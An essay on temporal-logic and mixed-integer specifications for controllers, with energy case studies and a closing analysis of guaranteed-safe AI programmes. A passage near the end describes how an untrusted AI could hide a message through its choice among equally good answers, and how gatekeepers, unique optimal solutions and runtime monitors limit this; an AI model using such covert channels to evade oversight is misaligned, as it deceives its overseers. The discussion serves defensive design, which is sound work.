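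Probabilistic temporal logic states rules such as "reach the goal without falling, with probability at least 0.95". The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the robot chooses an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. Suppose a robot can take a short route, on which it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls. On the long route, it reaches the goal with probability 0.5, has to turn back to the start with probability 0.48 and falls with probability 0.02. Let v be the highest achievable probability of success from the start. It is the solution of a linear program:

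minimise v subject to v ≥ 0.9 and v ≥ 0.5 + 0.48v.

The second constraint gives v ≥ 0.5/0.52, or about 0.962. The robot can therefore keep the rule by always taking the long route.

The program has no binary variables, even though the robot has a choice to make. In an equivalent linear program, the variables are the expected number of times the robot takes each action, and they form a flow like the one in the shortest-path problem. Although one robot cannot follow two routes at once, a flow split evenly between them is a valid policy because the robot can toss a coin to choose one. With coin tosses allowed, the linear program can also enforce several limits together, such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9 and enter the office with probability at most 0.2". If the operator forbids coin tosses, the robot can no longer mix policies, and a program with several limits generally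 needs binary variables.

For a rule without probabilities inside it, such as an LTL formula, the engineer first combines the model with an automaton and then solves the same kind of linear program. Nested probabilities are harder, as in "with probability at least 0.9, reach a place from which the robot returns to its charger with probability at least 0.99". Linear programs can check each probability separately, from the inside out. But if a single policy must satisfy all of them and may use memory of the past, the problem is undecidable in general.

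### Rules that compare runs

A hyperproperty is a rule about a set of runs rather than a single run. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on below 20 degrees and leaves it off otherwise. The temperature rises by 2 degrees per step when the heater is on and falls by 1 when it is off. One hyperproperty is that any two runs that start within 0.2 degrees of each other must stay within 1 degree of each other.

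A mixed-integer program can test this rule by including two copies of the thermostat model and searching for a pair of runs that breaks it. For example, it would find starting temperatures of 19.9 and 20.1, which lead to 21.9 and 19.1 after one step. If no such pair existed, the rule would hold over the horizon. A finite program with two or three copies of the model can therefore check rules about every pair or triple of runs.

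Other rules combine "for every" with "there is". For example, a hospital might want no observer to learn from a robot's movements whether it is carrying medicine. For every run with medicine, there must be a run without it that looks the same. Finding a violation means finding a run with medicine for which a second search, for a matching run without it, fails.

Bilevel programs have this structure, since a leader chooses first and a follower then solves their own optimisation problem. Basu and colleagues prove that when the follower has whole-number variables, the problem is complete for a complexity class that most researchers believe is harder than NP. Apart from boundaries, however, the sets these programs describe are finite unions of sets that ordinary mixed-integer programs can describe. Rules of this kind over a bounded horizon should therefore also have finite mixed-integer programs,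 but those programs may be exponentially larger than the rules.

### Counterfactual rules

A counterfactual rule compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a tank, the rule might require that the level never be more than 1 metre above where it would have been with the pump off. If the model is deterministic, a mixed-integer program can include a second copy of the tank with the same rainfall and consumption but no pumping. Rainfall and consumption affect both copies equally, so the difference between the levels is the total amount pumped, and the rule is another budget, which limits that total to 1 metre of water in the tank.

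When outcomes are uncertain, a Markov decision process does not contain enough information to judge a rule about what would have happened under a different action. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The same patients might recover either way, in which case the drug harms nobody. Or the drug might cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering, in which case it harms half of all patients. Both cases give the same transition probabilities, so the rule "do not harm anyone who would have recovered untreated" is neither true nor false in the model.

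A causal model adds the missing information, which is how each patient would respond to each treatment. If the model consists of 1,000 equally likely cases, a program can include two copies of the model for each case and a binary variable that equals 1 if harm occurs. To keep the probability of harm at 1% or less, at most 10 of these variables may equal 1. If the unknowns are continuous, the probability is an integral, and exact finite programs exist only in special cases.

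## What have temporal-logic controllers achieved in buildings, microgrids and power systems?

In simulations, temporal-logic controllers have restored grid frequency within a deadline, kept an aircraft's power supply from shutting down and kept a data centre running during a grid fault. Most researchers compared them with controllers designed without the temporal-logic specification, so these results are weak evidence of how a good conventional model would have performed.

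Energy is a fair field for that comparison because its models are nearly linear. *Baseline-improved Economic Model Predictive Control for Optimal Microgrid Dispatch* (2025) uses the standard microgrid model, in which the only state is a battery's charge and the planner chooses the battery's power and the import from the main grid. Charging a 50 kWh battery at 10 kW for an hour raises its charge by 20 percentage points. If the site uses another 9 kW during that hour and its solar panels supply 6 kW, it must import 13 kW. Many of the rules concern time, since grid codes limit how far a voltage or frequency may stray from its range and for how long.

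Conventional optimisers are also strong in these applications. According to *Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026), microgrid controllers already use mixed-integer programs to switch generators on and off. *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids* (2026) includes minimum up-times and down-times, and *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (2025) describes home-energy controllers that convert on/off logic into linear constraints without temporal logic.

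### Plan, apply the first step, plan again

Most of these controllers use receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. The controller plans over a limited horizon, applies only the first step of the plan, then measures the system and plans again to correct for errors in the model and the forecast.

A controller that replans at every step can obey a rule in every plan and still break it over the whole run. Suppose a room is at 18 °C, its heater can add 2 degrees per step, and the room loses no heat. The rule requires that, at every step, the room is at 20 °C now or within the next two steps. At step 0 the controller plans to wait for one step and then heat, which would bring the room to 20 °C at step 2. It waits, and at step 1 the room is still at 18 °C. The same plan is valid again because the deadline is now step 3. The controller can repeat this forever, so the room never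 reaches 20 °C even though every plan is valid.

The remedy is to keep enforcing the rule for windows that began in the past. At step 1, the rule still applies to the window covering steps 0 to 2. The room was at 18 °C at steps 0 and 1, so the heater must run now to bring it to 20 °C at step 2. Sadraddini and Belta store the recent history and impose the rule on every window that the current input can still affect. They prove that the whole run then obeys the rule, provided the controller finds a plan at every step. Raman and colleagues also keep past steps, and their proof assumes exact forecasts of outside disturbances.

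The controller may fail to find a plan even if all its earlier plans were valid. For example, a cheap plan might hold the room at exactly 20 °C until the forecast shows a cold front that the heater is too weak to handle. *Formal Synthesis of Robust Koopman-Model Predictive Control* (Hirose, Mochiyama and Susuki, 2026) describes guaranteeing that this won't happen as an open problem for STL controllers. Conventional predictive control has a mature theory for guaranteeing this by constraining the state at the end of each plan.

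A separate monitor can warn of a violation in advance. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems* (2025) considers a building whose temperature must return to between 20 and 25 °C within 5 minutes of any deviation. Every minute, the monitor checks whether any heater setting could still meet the deadline. In one example, it finds that the temperature at minute 13 makes a violation unavoidable.

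### Heating rooms

The building study by Raman and colleagues, first published in 2014, models rooms and walls as a network that stores and conducts heat. They fitted the model to historical data and show that it matches measurements from a zone of a library at the University of California, Berkeley. The controller sets the flow of conditioned air, which enters at a constant temperature. The room must be above a comfort temperature whenever it is occupied, and the controller knows the occupancy in advance. It plans 24 half-hour steps and minimises the total air flow, as a measure of heating cost.

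Gurobi solved each program in 0.15 seconds. Generating the program took 4.1 seconds but is needed only once, so the method is easily fast enough for a building. The paper shows the room temperature over time but reports no energy saving and does not compare the controller with any other.

The rule is also too simple to test temporal logic. Once the controller knows when people will be in the room, the rule is a lower limit on the temperature at each occupied step, which needs no binary variables. The study used the exact-robustness encoding, which adds binary variables, so its program was harder to solve than a handwritten version would have been. The nonlinearity comes from the physics, because the heat delivered depends on the air flow multiplied by a temperature difference, which a mixed-integer linear program can only approximate.

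Later work on buildings has dealt with uncertainty and nonlinearity. In *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) require a heating and cooling system to satisfy its temporal-logic formula with high probability under random disturbances. Their method solves optimization problems with linear constraints at each step and does not need the exact probability distributions. In *Koopman-Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Miyashita, Susuki and Ishigame (2022) control a hospital's warm-water supply for dialysis in a numerical test.

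### Grid frequency

Grid frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. The second case study by Raman and colleagues concerns a grid with several areas. Each area has a control error, which combines its frequency deviation with the difference between its planned and actual exchange of power with its neighbours. Whenever the error exceeds 0.01, it must fall below 0.01 again within a set delay. The controller meets this rule with as little extra balancing power as possible, and it succeeded in simulations with delays of 5 and 10 seconds. An earlier method minimised the error itself, but the paper does not compare the two numerically.

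*Synthesizing Distributed Energy Resources in Microgrids with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Olama and colleagues, 2018) studies a microgrid with one 2-megawatt diesel generator and two 1-megawatt wind turbines. When the frequency drops, a turbine can slow its rotor slightly and feed the released energy into the grid. A mixed-integer program decides when each turbine does this over 4 seconds, in steps of 0.02 seconds, using 400 on/off variables. The frequency may never deviate by more than 0.5 Hz. If it deviates by more than 0.45 Hz, it must return to within 0.45 Hz in at most a second and stay there.

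Solving such a program during a fault would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues solve it beforehand for a worst-case disturbance of 0.7 megawatts. When the measured frequency shows that a severe disturbance has begun, the turbines follow the stored schedule. The program uses a simplified linear model, and the researchers tighten the 0.45 Hz limit slightly so that the full nonlinear simulation also satisfies the rule. As a baseline, they solve the same program without the formula.

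Other groups have applied temporal logic to grid frequency using different methods. *Controller Synthesis of Wind Turbine Generator and Energy Storage System* (2019) coordinates wind turbines with storage, and *Formal Controller Synthesis for Frequency Regulation Utilising Electric Vehicles* (2020) starts from an LTL rule for a grid supported by electric vehicles. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) uses STL to assess a power system's resilience rather than to control it.

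### An aircraft power converter

The September 2026 paper by Hirose and colleagues concerns a converter that turns an aircraft's alternating current into 270-volt direct current. If the voltage dips, the converter draws more current to restore it, but the supply shuts down if the current stays above 82 amperes for two cycles, or 5 milliseconds. The STL rule requires the average voltage to stay at 250 volts or more until the current is back within its limits, which must happen within two cycles.

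Hirose and colleagues simulated a sudden drop of 20 volts. With the temporal-logic rule, the excess current ended in time, whereas under the same controller without the rule it lasted three cycles and the supply shut down.

The converter's behaviour is nonlinear, so the controller uses an approximate model fitted to data and tightens every predicate by a bound on the model's error. The researchers prove that the real system then obeys the rule with a chosen probability, as long as the program has a solution. But they set the constant in the error bound by trial and error. With 0.003 the converter broke the rule, with 0.005 it obeyed, and with 0.01 the program had no solution. The proof applies only if the constant actually bounds the error, which a successful simulation doesn't establish.

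Speed is the bigger problem. The controller has to choose a new input every 2.5 milliseconds, and Gurobi took 338 milliseconds on average. In a November follow-up, *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Hirose, Mochiyama and Susuki (2026) remove the binary variables. They treat the rule's robustness as one more state variable, learn from 33,000 simulated samples how it changes, and require its predicted value to be at least zero, which takes only one linear constraint per step. The new test used a sudden rise of 30 volts and a similar "until" rule. The table gives average solving times for Gurobi and for quadprog, a solver for quadratic programs without binary variables.

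| Controller | quadprog | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|
| no rule | 11.3 ms | 36.8 ms |
| rule, with learned robustness | 14.3 ms | 37.4 ms |
| rule, with binary variables | – | 77.0 ms |

Both versions with the rule brought the voltage down in time, but the version without it did not. The learned version adds almost no solving time, but its constraint no longer represents the rule exactly, because the predicted robustness may be wrong and the paper gives no bound on that error. Even its fastest solving time is nearly six times the control period.

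### A data centre in a grid fault

When the grid voltage drops, a data centre's protective equipment may disconnect it. In Virginia in 2024, one fault on a transmission line caused data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of load at once, and a similar event in July 2026 reportedly involved about 3,000. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is developing a rule that would require large sites to stay connected. Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers*, write the rule for low voltage as three STL clauses:

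- During the fault, the site's internal voltage stays above the level at which its equipment disconnects.
- During the fault, the site draws at least a minimum amount of power. At 70% of normal voltage, for example, the minimum is 70% of its earlier draw. Below 50% of normal voltage there is no minimum.
- Within 2 seconds of the voltage's return, the site draws at least 90% of its earlier power and keeps doing so for a set time.

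The site can act through the power converters of its batteries and backup supplies, which can deliver both real and reactive power. Reactive power raises the internal voltage without delivering energy. Real power P and reactive power Q share one limit, P² + Q² ≤ S², where S is the converter's rating. A converter rated at 25 megavolt-amperes (MVA) that supplies 20 megavars of reactive power can handle only 15 megawatts of real power.

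Wang and colleagues simulated a 200-megawatt site on a model grid with 140 nodes. To test the controller, they gave each of the site's eight computing units a 40 MVA converter. The controller replanned every 0.02 seconds and kept the site connected during voltage drops to 83%, 70% and 54% of normal. Without a controller, the site disconnected almost at once. They also compared it with a published controller that holds the internal voltage near its normal value and penalizes control effort. With a high penalty, the site disconnected at the start of the fault; with a medium one, it disconnected 0.34 seconds later; and with a low one, it stayed connected.

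The solver proved that no controller could obey the rule with the original 25 MVA converters under the assumed fault and workload. Between 65% and 62% of normal voltage, the site can either stay connected or draw the required power, but not both. Below 62%, it cannot stay connected. Wang and colleagues then searched for the smallest fix, which was to enlarge the converters to 38 MVA. Limiting the site to 32% of its full power would remove the conflict between the two requirements, but the site would still disconnect below 62%.

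### Could a conventional model have stated these rules?

All of these rules have short mixed-integer versions. In the table, z(t) and e(t) are binary variables.

| System | Rule | Conventional constraints |
|---|---|---|
| rooms | warm whenever occupied | a lower limit on the temperature at each occupied step |
| grid areas | error below 0.01 again within τ steps | z(t) + … + z(t+τ) ≥ 1, where z(t) = 1 forces the error below 0.01 |
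| microgrid | deviation within 0.45 Hz for good within 1 second | deviation ≤ 0.45 + 0.05e(t), and e(t) + e(s) ≤ 1 for steps a second or more apart |
| aircraft converter, September | voltage at least 250 V until the current is within limits, at most 2 cycles later | voltage ≥ 250 at every step, and z(t) + z(t+1) + z(t+2) ≥ 1, where z(t) = 1 forces the current within limits |
| data centre | stay connected, draw the minimum, recover | lower limits at each step, and a binary variable for each step at which the recovery might begin |

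The converter's "until" rule applies at every step, and Hirose and colleagues use the stricter form of "until", which requires the voltage to be at least 250 volts even at a step when the current is within its limits. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring that the voltage always be at least 250 volts and that the current be within its limits at least once in any three consecutive steps.

For the grid areas, a good automatic translation gives nearly the same constraint as the handwritten one. "Whenever the error is large, it is small within τ steps" means the same as "at every step, the error is small within τ steps", because the window includes the current step. A literal translation of the first wording counts the current step twice, so the relaxation can set every z to 1/7 instead of 1/6 when τ is 5. Using the second wording removes this small difference.

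None of these studies compared its controller with a handwritten mixed-integer model. Zhang et al. and Hirose et al. removed the rule and kept everything else the same, which shows that the rule changes the outcome but not that temporal logic is needed to state it. In the data-centre study, the penalty controller's objective included no clause of the grid code, so its failures are unsurprising. A program with the limits from the table would have been a much stronger baseline.

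The data-centre study offers some evidence that temporal logic is useful for writing rules down. ERCOT's text refers to a site's "pre-disturbance level" without saying how to measure it, which matters because the power draw of an AI training job can swing within seconds. The text also requires power to "return" to 90%, which a momentary spike would satisfy. Wang and colleagues found both gaps when they wrote the formulas, and they added the holding time in the third clause to rule out such spikes. An engineer writing the constraints by hand would have faced the same gaps but might not have noticed them. Wang and colleagues' language can also express the Danish grid code, which has the same structure but different numbers, with recovery targets of 80%, 90% and 95% after 5, 20 and 30 seconds.

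### When no plan obeys every rule

A controller must choose some input at every step, even if the solver reports that no plan exists. Keeping past windows in the program makes it more likely that no plan exists. If the heater in the earlier example fails and the room is still at 18 °C at step 2, no later input can satisfy the requirement for the window from steps 0 to 2. The program then has no solution, although heating the room would still be sensible.

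Softening the rules avoids this. Raman and colleagues allow the robustness to fall slightly below zero, and Sadraddini and Belta add a slack variable with a heavy penalty, as in the example of the tank whose pump was too weak. Hirose and colleagues also suggest soft constraints as a fallback, but acknowledge that the controller may then break the rule.

With several rules, it is hard to set penalties that reflect which rule matters more. Suppose a microgrid cannot both keep its frequency within the limit and keep its rooms warm. Plan A exceeds the frequency limit by 0.1 Hz, and plan B leaves the rooms 3 degrees too cold. With penalties of 10 per hertz and 1 per degree, A's total penalty is 1 and B's is 3, so the solver chooses A. Raising the frequency penalty to 100 per hertz increases A's total to 10, and the solver chooses B. But a plan that exceeds the frequency limit by only 0.02 Hz would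 have a total of 2, and the solver would choose it over B. However high the frequency penalty is, the solver can still choose a small enough frequency violation over cold rooms.

Ranking the rules solves this problem. The solver first minimises the violation of the most important rule, then fixes that value as a constraint and repeats the process for each remaining rule in order of importance. This works with any of the mixed-integer encodings but requires solving one program per rule.

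Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, need only one program. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. With levels from 0 to 99, a plan with level 5 on the first rule and 0 on the second scores 500, and a plan with levels 0 and 60 scores 60, so the second plan is preferred. Violations that round to the same level count as equal.

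The tests involve cars, not energy systems. In one example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, so the car must either stop making progress or leave its lane for a while. Avoiding a collision is the highest-ranked rule, and on the best path the car overtakes and then returns to its lane. The solver samples candidate inputs, so it does not prove that its plan violates the rules as little as possible.

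In the data-centre study, Wang and colleagues made staying connected a strict requirement and the power minimum a best effort when voltage was at 63% of normal. The site could then draw 92 megawatts, 34 short of the 126-megawatt minimum.

### ARIA's energy pilots

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists energy networks as a possible application. One of its energy projects, SAGEflex at Oxford, deals with electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Millions of these devices could help balance the British grid, but a central controller could not manage them all. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, AI agents could learn to coordinate them, but the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting such agents.

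The project aims to build increasingly large and complex test problems and a software platform for training and comparing such agents. It then plans to extend the platform to ARIA's "gatekeeper" workflow, which is meant to supply the missing guarantees. Its page lists two outputs from 2026. One is a learning method that coordinates large numbers of devices within the limits of the network. The other uses reinforcement learning to adjust the power limits of a data centre's processors so that the site helps stabilise grid frequency. The page lists no formal specification, in temporal logic or any other language, and no verified controller.

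ARIA's programme page does not describe the other energy pilot, SAINTES at Exeter, so neither page provides evidence about temporal logic in energy control. A specification for SAGEflex's data-centre problem may be close, because ERCOT's draft also covers frequency disturbances. Wang and colleagues expect their language to express those clauses, although the model of the site and its controls would have to change.

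## Is a richer specification language what guaranteed-safe AI adds to certified optimisation?

For problems with a limited horizon and linear constraints, the specification language adds almost no new rules to certified optimisation, whose answers come with proofs that others can check. It does make some useful tests easier, because a program can negate, compare and monitor a formula more readily than a list of constraints. The more ambitious parts of guaranteed-safe AI lie outside the language, including proofs about learned controllers and ways to use answers from untrusted AI systems. Much of this work is still at the planning stage.

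### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification, overestimating the possible effects where necessary. They say the specification should reflect limits on risk that society has chosen, ideally through collective deliberation. The verifier has to produce a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

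They also rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide. Specifications run from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything that humans might want in every context). A plain-English rule that a black-box AI interprets is level 2, and handwritten formal rules for limited properties are level 3. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a sound limit on the probability of failure is level 9.

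The water tank planner already has all three components. The tank's equations are a world model, the rule is a level 3 specification, and an exact solver that produces a checkable proof would be a level 9 verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues count such systems as part of the background to their proposal. They note that automated planners can verify themselves, since the plans they generate both reach a goal and satisfy a safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also call writing such specifications routine in controller design.

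### Richer than reward functions

Dalrymple and colleagues compare their richer specifications, such as hyperproperties and counterfactual rules, with reward functions, not with optimisation constraints. A reward function scores an AI system's behaviour, and the system learns to maximise its expected total score. The comparison is natural because much of the AI safety literature describes good behaviour this way.

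Suppose a robot can go through an office and always reach its goal, or take a detour that avoids the office but reaches the goal only 88% of the time. The operator wants the robot to reach the goal with probability at least 0.9 and to enter the office with probability at most 0.2. Going through the office 18% of the time satisfies both limits. No combination of a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for entering the office will reliably produce this behaviour. If the reward is 100 points and the penalty is less than 12, the robot always goes through the office. If the penalty is more than 12, it always takes the detour. At exactly 12, every mixture of the two routes scores 88 on average, including those that break the limits.

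If q is the share of trips through the office, the limits are 0.88 + 0.12q ≥ 0.9 and q ≤ 0.2. A linear program can enforce both. Dalrymple and colleagues list combinations of linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching particular states among the possible specifications for guaranteed-safe AI.

They also require specifications that an AI system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pursuing a higher score. Their concern is Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimises it. Optimisation constraints can also be satisfied completely, but if the problem also has an objective, the pressure to optimise remains. The cheapest plan for the tank reaches exactly 8 metres, so if 8 is the wrong number, the plan is wrong too.

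### Three views of what is new

ARIA comes closest to the view that the specification language is new. In the original programme thesis, first published in 2024, Dalrymple defines specifications as statements about counterfactual probabilities, such as a limit on the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. Dalrymple expected such statements to need an extended language, with its own symbols for counterfactuals, worst cases, regret and limits on probability.

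Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, wrote the new thesis that ARIA published in May 2026. In it she compares the aim to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which led to the database language SQL. The analogy suggests a good argument for the language. SQL separated the question from the method of finding the answer, so many different database programs could answer the same query, although it did not let computers calculate anything new. ARIA wants one framework for models, rules and proofs that can mix continuous motion, discrete events, chance and ignorance. Many problems that mix these have no exact mixed-integer program.

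However, being able to state a problem in a language does not make it solvable. The limit on injuries also needs a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, which no notation can supply. In May 2026, ARIA was still aiming to deliver a reference definition of the language.

The richer specification language is a front end to mixed-integer constraints. No published author seems to make this argument about guaranteed-safe AI, but the results on bounded STL support it. Mixed-integer constraints can express the same rules, apart from details at the boundaries, and operations researchers already had faster constraints for some of them. The original ARIA thesis also lists branch-and-bound certificates among the proofs its framework should accept, so under that plan certified optimisation is one of the tools within guaranteed-safe AI.

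The argument covers only bounded problems with linear models and predicates. It has little bearing on a controller that must run indefinitely or a model with continuous random variables.

Guaranteed-safe AI adds proofs about controllers rather than a richer specification language. A mixed-integer program usually proves something about one plan, but a controller reacts to whatever happens, so a proof about it has to cover every state it might meet. Suppose a tank's controller moves the level halfway towards 5 metres at each step, while rain and consumption change the level by up to 1 metre either way. If the level starts between 3 and 7 metres, it stays there. From 3 metres, the controller aims for 4 and the level ends up between 3 and 5. From 7 metres, it aims for 6 and the level ends up between 5 and 7. The range from 3 to 7 is a certificate, and checking its two ends takes only a few sums.

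If a neural network chose the inflow instead, the check would have to cover every level in the range. For a small network of piecewise-linear units, this check is again a mixed-integer program, which searches for a level from which the network's chosen inflow would lead out of the range. For large networks and complicated systems, ARIA hopes to train a second network to act as the certificate, because finding one by hand would be infeasible and checking one takes much less computation than finding it. Control theorists have long used such certificates, and ARIA hopes AI can find them for systems that were previously out of reach.

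Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) that world models need to be sound rather than exact. For example, a model may put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. The tank's "up to 1 metre either way" is a model of this kind, and planners who prepare for worst-case disturbances use the same idea.

A less familiar feature is that the AI producing the answer may be untrustworthy. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, explains in the discussion below Ammann's post that the AI must supply a proof with its solution, and a simple "gatekeeper" program lets the solution through only if the proof is correct. Ammann adds that the AI should prove that its solution is the only one, because otherwise it could hide a message in its choice among equally good answers. In the small tank that must reach 2 metres within three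 steps, infinitely many pumping schedules use the minimum of 2 metres of water, so a planner could send a signal through its choice. If the objective is instead to minimise the sum of the squared inflows, the only optimal plan pumps two thirds of a metre at each step. The planner can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

Critics doubt that much of this will work. One commenter on the post, who attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted, called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The commenter also objected that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility but about general AI when discussing importance. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was funding projects that would test it. Ammann accepts part of the criticism. The post says that the approach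 suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for formal safety rules.

### What a separate formula allows

A formula that stands apart from the solver's constraints has several uses even if it expresses nothing new.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that regulators and the public could challenge an explicit specification, which they cannot do when a company trains and tests its system in private. "Always stay below 2.5 metres" is easier to examine than the dozens of inequalities that enforce it. But a nested formula is hard to read without training, so most people would need a translation or examples of what the formula allows. This need will probably grow. ARIA expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, and it funds work on tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples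 and hidden assumptions.

A temporal-logic formula can also be used to monitor a system in operation, because a program can evaluate it on sensor data without knowing how the planner works. Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to check the world model as well, and to hand over to a backup controller if the data contradict it. This check is useful because the guarantee holds only relative to the model, although the sceptical commenter argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof relative to it holds in reality with probability at least 0.999²⁴, or about 98%, over 24 steps. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound falls to about 37%.

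This is a reason to verify one short period at a time. Ammann describes an architecture in which a powerful controller may act only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. Verification then needs to cover only the next step or two.

Engineers can also give the same formula to different solvers. If an SMT solver and a mixed-integer solver give different answers about whether a plan exists, at least one of the encodings or solvers has a fault. A formula written separately from the constraints can also expose errors in published models. For example, a solver could search for a schedule that satisfies the formula but violates the misprinted up-time constraint in Rajan and Takriti's paper. It would return one in which the generator runs for exactly its minimum up-time.

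Such comparisons depend on negation. A program can negate a formula without making it much longer, but mixed-integer constraints are harder to negate because a plan violates them only if every setting of the extra binary variables fails. The two-sided encoding avoids this problem, but many fast encodings are one-sided.

### Finding contradictions

*STLSAT* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether any signal can satisfy a whole set of STL rules at once, before anyone plans with them. An engineer can also use it to test whether a rule is redundant, by negating that rule and checking it together with the others. If no signal satisfies this combination, the other rules already imply the original rule.

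Their example is a crop-irrigation controller with three rules about the flow of water, in litres per minute:

- At every step from 0 to 100, the flow must reach 50 at some point between 10 and 40 steps later.
- At every step from 0 to 120, if the flow is at least 50, it must fall below 5 within 10 steps and stay there for another 30.
- The flow must stay below 100 from step 0 to step 120.

The two rules cannot both be satisfied, although each looks sensible alone. The first requires the flow to reach 50 at some step from 10 to 40. The second requires it to fall below 5 at some later step s and stay there until step s + 30. But the first rule also applies at step s − 10, where it requires a flow of 50 at some step from s to s + 30. Shortening the quiet period from 30 steps to 29 removes the conflict.

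The tool finds the contradiction in less than a second and identifies the first two rules as its source. Commercial mixed-integer solvers can also return a small set of conflicting constraints, but after an automatic translation these are inequalities on truth variables, which an engineer has to trace back to the rules.

Checking tools can be wrong too. Zamponi and colleagues found that an earlier tool, which two of the same developers had worked on, accepted some rules that are impossible to satisfy. In one example, for every step from 0 to 5, x ≥ 0 must hold at that step or two steps later, and x must be negative from step 3 to step 5. Since x is negative at step 3, it must be nonnegative at step 5, which contradicts the second requirement. To save time, the earlier tool jumped from step 3 to step 5 and moved the requirement for step 5 to step 7, so it missed the conflict. For the new method,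 the researchers wrote proofs by hand and then, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, had the proof assistant Lean check them.

This kind of check covers only the rules. Consistent rules may still be wrong, or a particular system may be unable to meet them, just as the data centre could not meet the grid rules with its original converters.

### When the formula is wrong

A proof that a plan satisfies a formula is no help if the formula doesn't match what people meant. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that "harm" is vague and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the world. Safety is usually easier to specify for a tank or a generator, but someone still has to translate the English into a formula.

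Language models can translate natural language into temporal logic, with varying success. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that translation systems had near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks, but these tested only logical structure, not grounding, the step that connects a phrase such as "the loading bay" to the right object in a particular system. In *GinSign* (2025), the translator Lang2LTL scored 100% for logical structure on three sets of instructions. When the grounding also had to be right, its score fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for a warehouse.

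Newer models do better on other tests. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, compared translators on three benchmarks, counting a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. They ran the two large cloud models once each. Their own translator picks from lists of allowed answers instead of generating text, and is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

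| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' translator | Best fine-tuned local language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| errands for a robot | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| nested rules with unfamiliar structures | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% | 52.2% |
| commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 83.6% |

Even the best-scoring model makes too many errors for its translations to be used as a safety specification without checking. If a model translates each rule correctly 97.2% of the time and its errors are independent, a ten-rule specification will be entirely correct about 75% of the time. At 74% per rule, that falls to about 5%. Real requirements are also often longer and vaguer than the test sentences, which were fairly clean and included rover commands paraphrased by a language model.

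Wrong translations are usually valid formulas, so a solver will accept them and may return a plan with a correct proof. Schön and colleagues' translator always produces a valid formula, even when it is the wrong one. Ambiguous English makes this problem worse. In one of their examples, a robot is told to keep out of parking lot 2 after any visit to street 5, until it gets to house 4. The standard "until" also requires the robot to reach house 4 eventually, but the person who gave the instruction may have meant only that parking lot 2 is off limits in the meantime.

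A formal language does make such differences easier to find. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. For the two readings of "until", a solver would return a path on which the robot passes street 5, avoids parking lot 2 and never visits house 4. The user can say whether this is acceptable without reading either formula. The method fails if both candidates contain the same mistake or omit the same rule.

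### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's original plan could have tested guaranteed-safe AI against ordinary optimisation. The ARIA thesis of 2024 gave each part of the programme a sceptical claim to disprove. The tooling teams were to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning team was to show that systems with proofs can compete economically, and the applications teams were to show that organisations would use them. Economic value was central to the strategy. Dalrymple hoped rival AI developers would agree to use their most powerful systems only with quantitative guarantees. By the thesis's estimate, this required a path of less than 15 years that yields more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

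In August 2024, ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten applications teams, aiming to rebut the claim that guaranteed-safe AI would add no economic value beyond mainstream AI. One criterion was that a problem must already have a method, however approximate or costly, with which teams could compare new controllers quantitatively. For scheduling power stations, that method would normally be a mixed-integer program, so the call could have produced the comparison with a good conventional model that published studies of temporal-logic controllers lack. But the comparison would have been between whole systems, so a better result might have come from a better forecast or solver rather than the specification language. ARIA excluded verified software on the grounds that the AI community already considered it possible and valuable.

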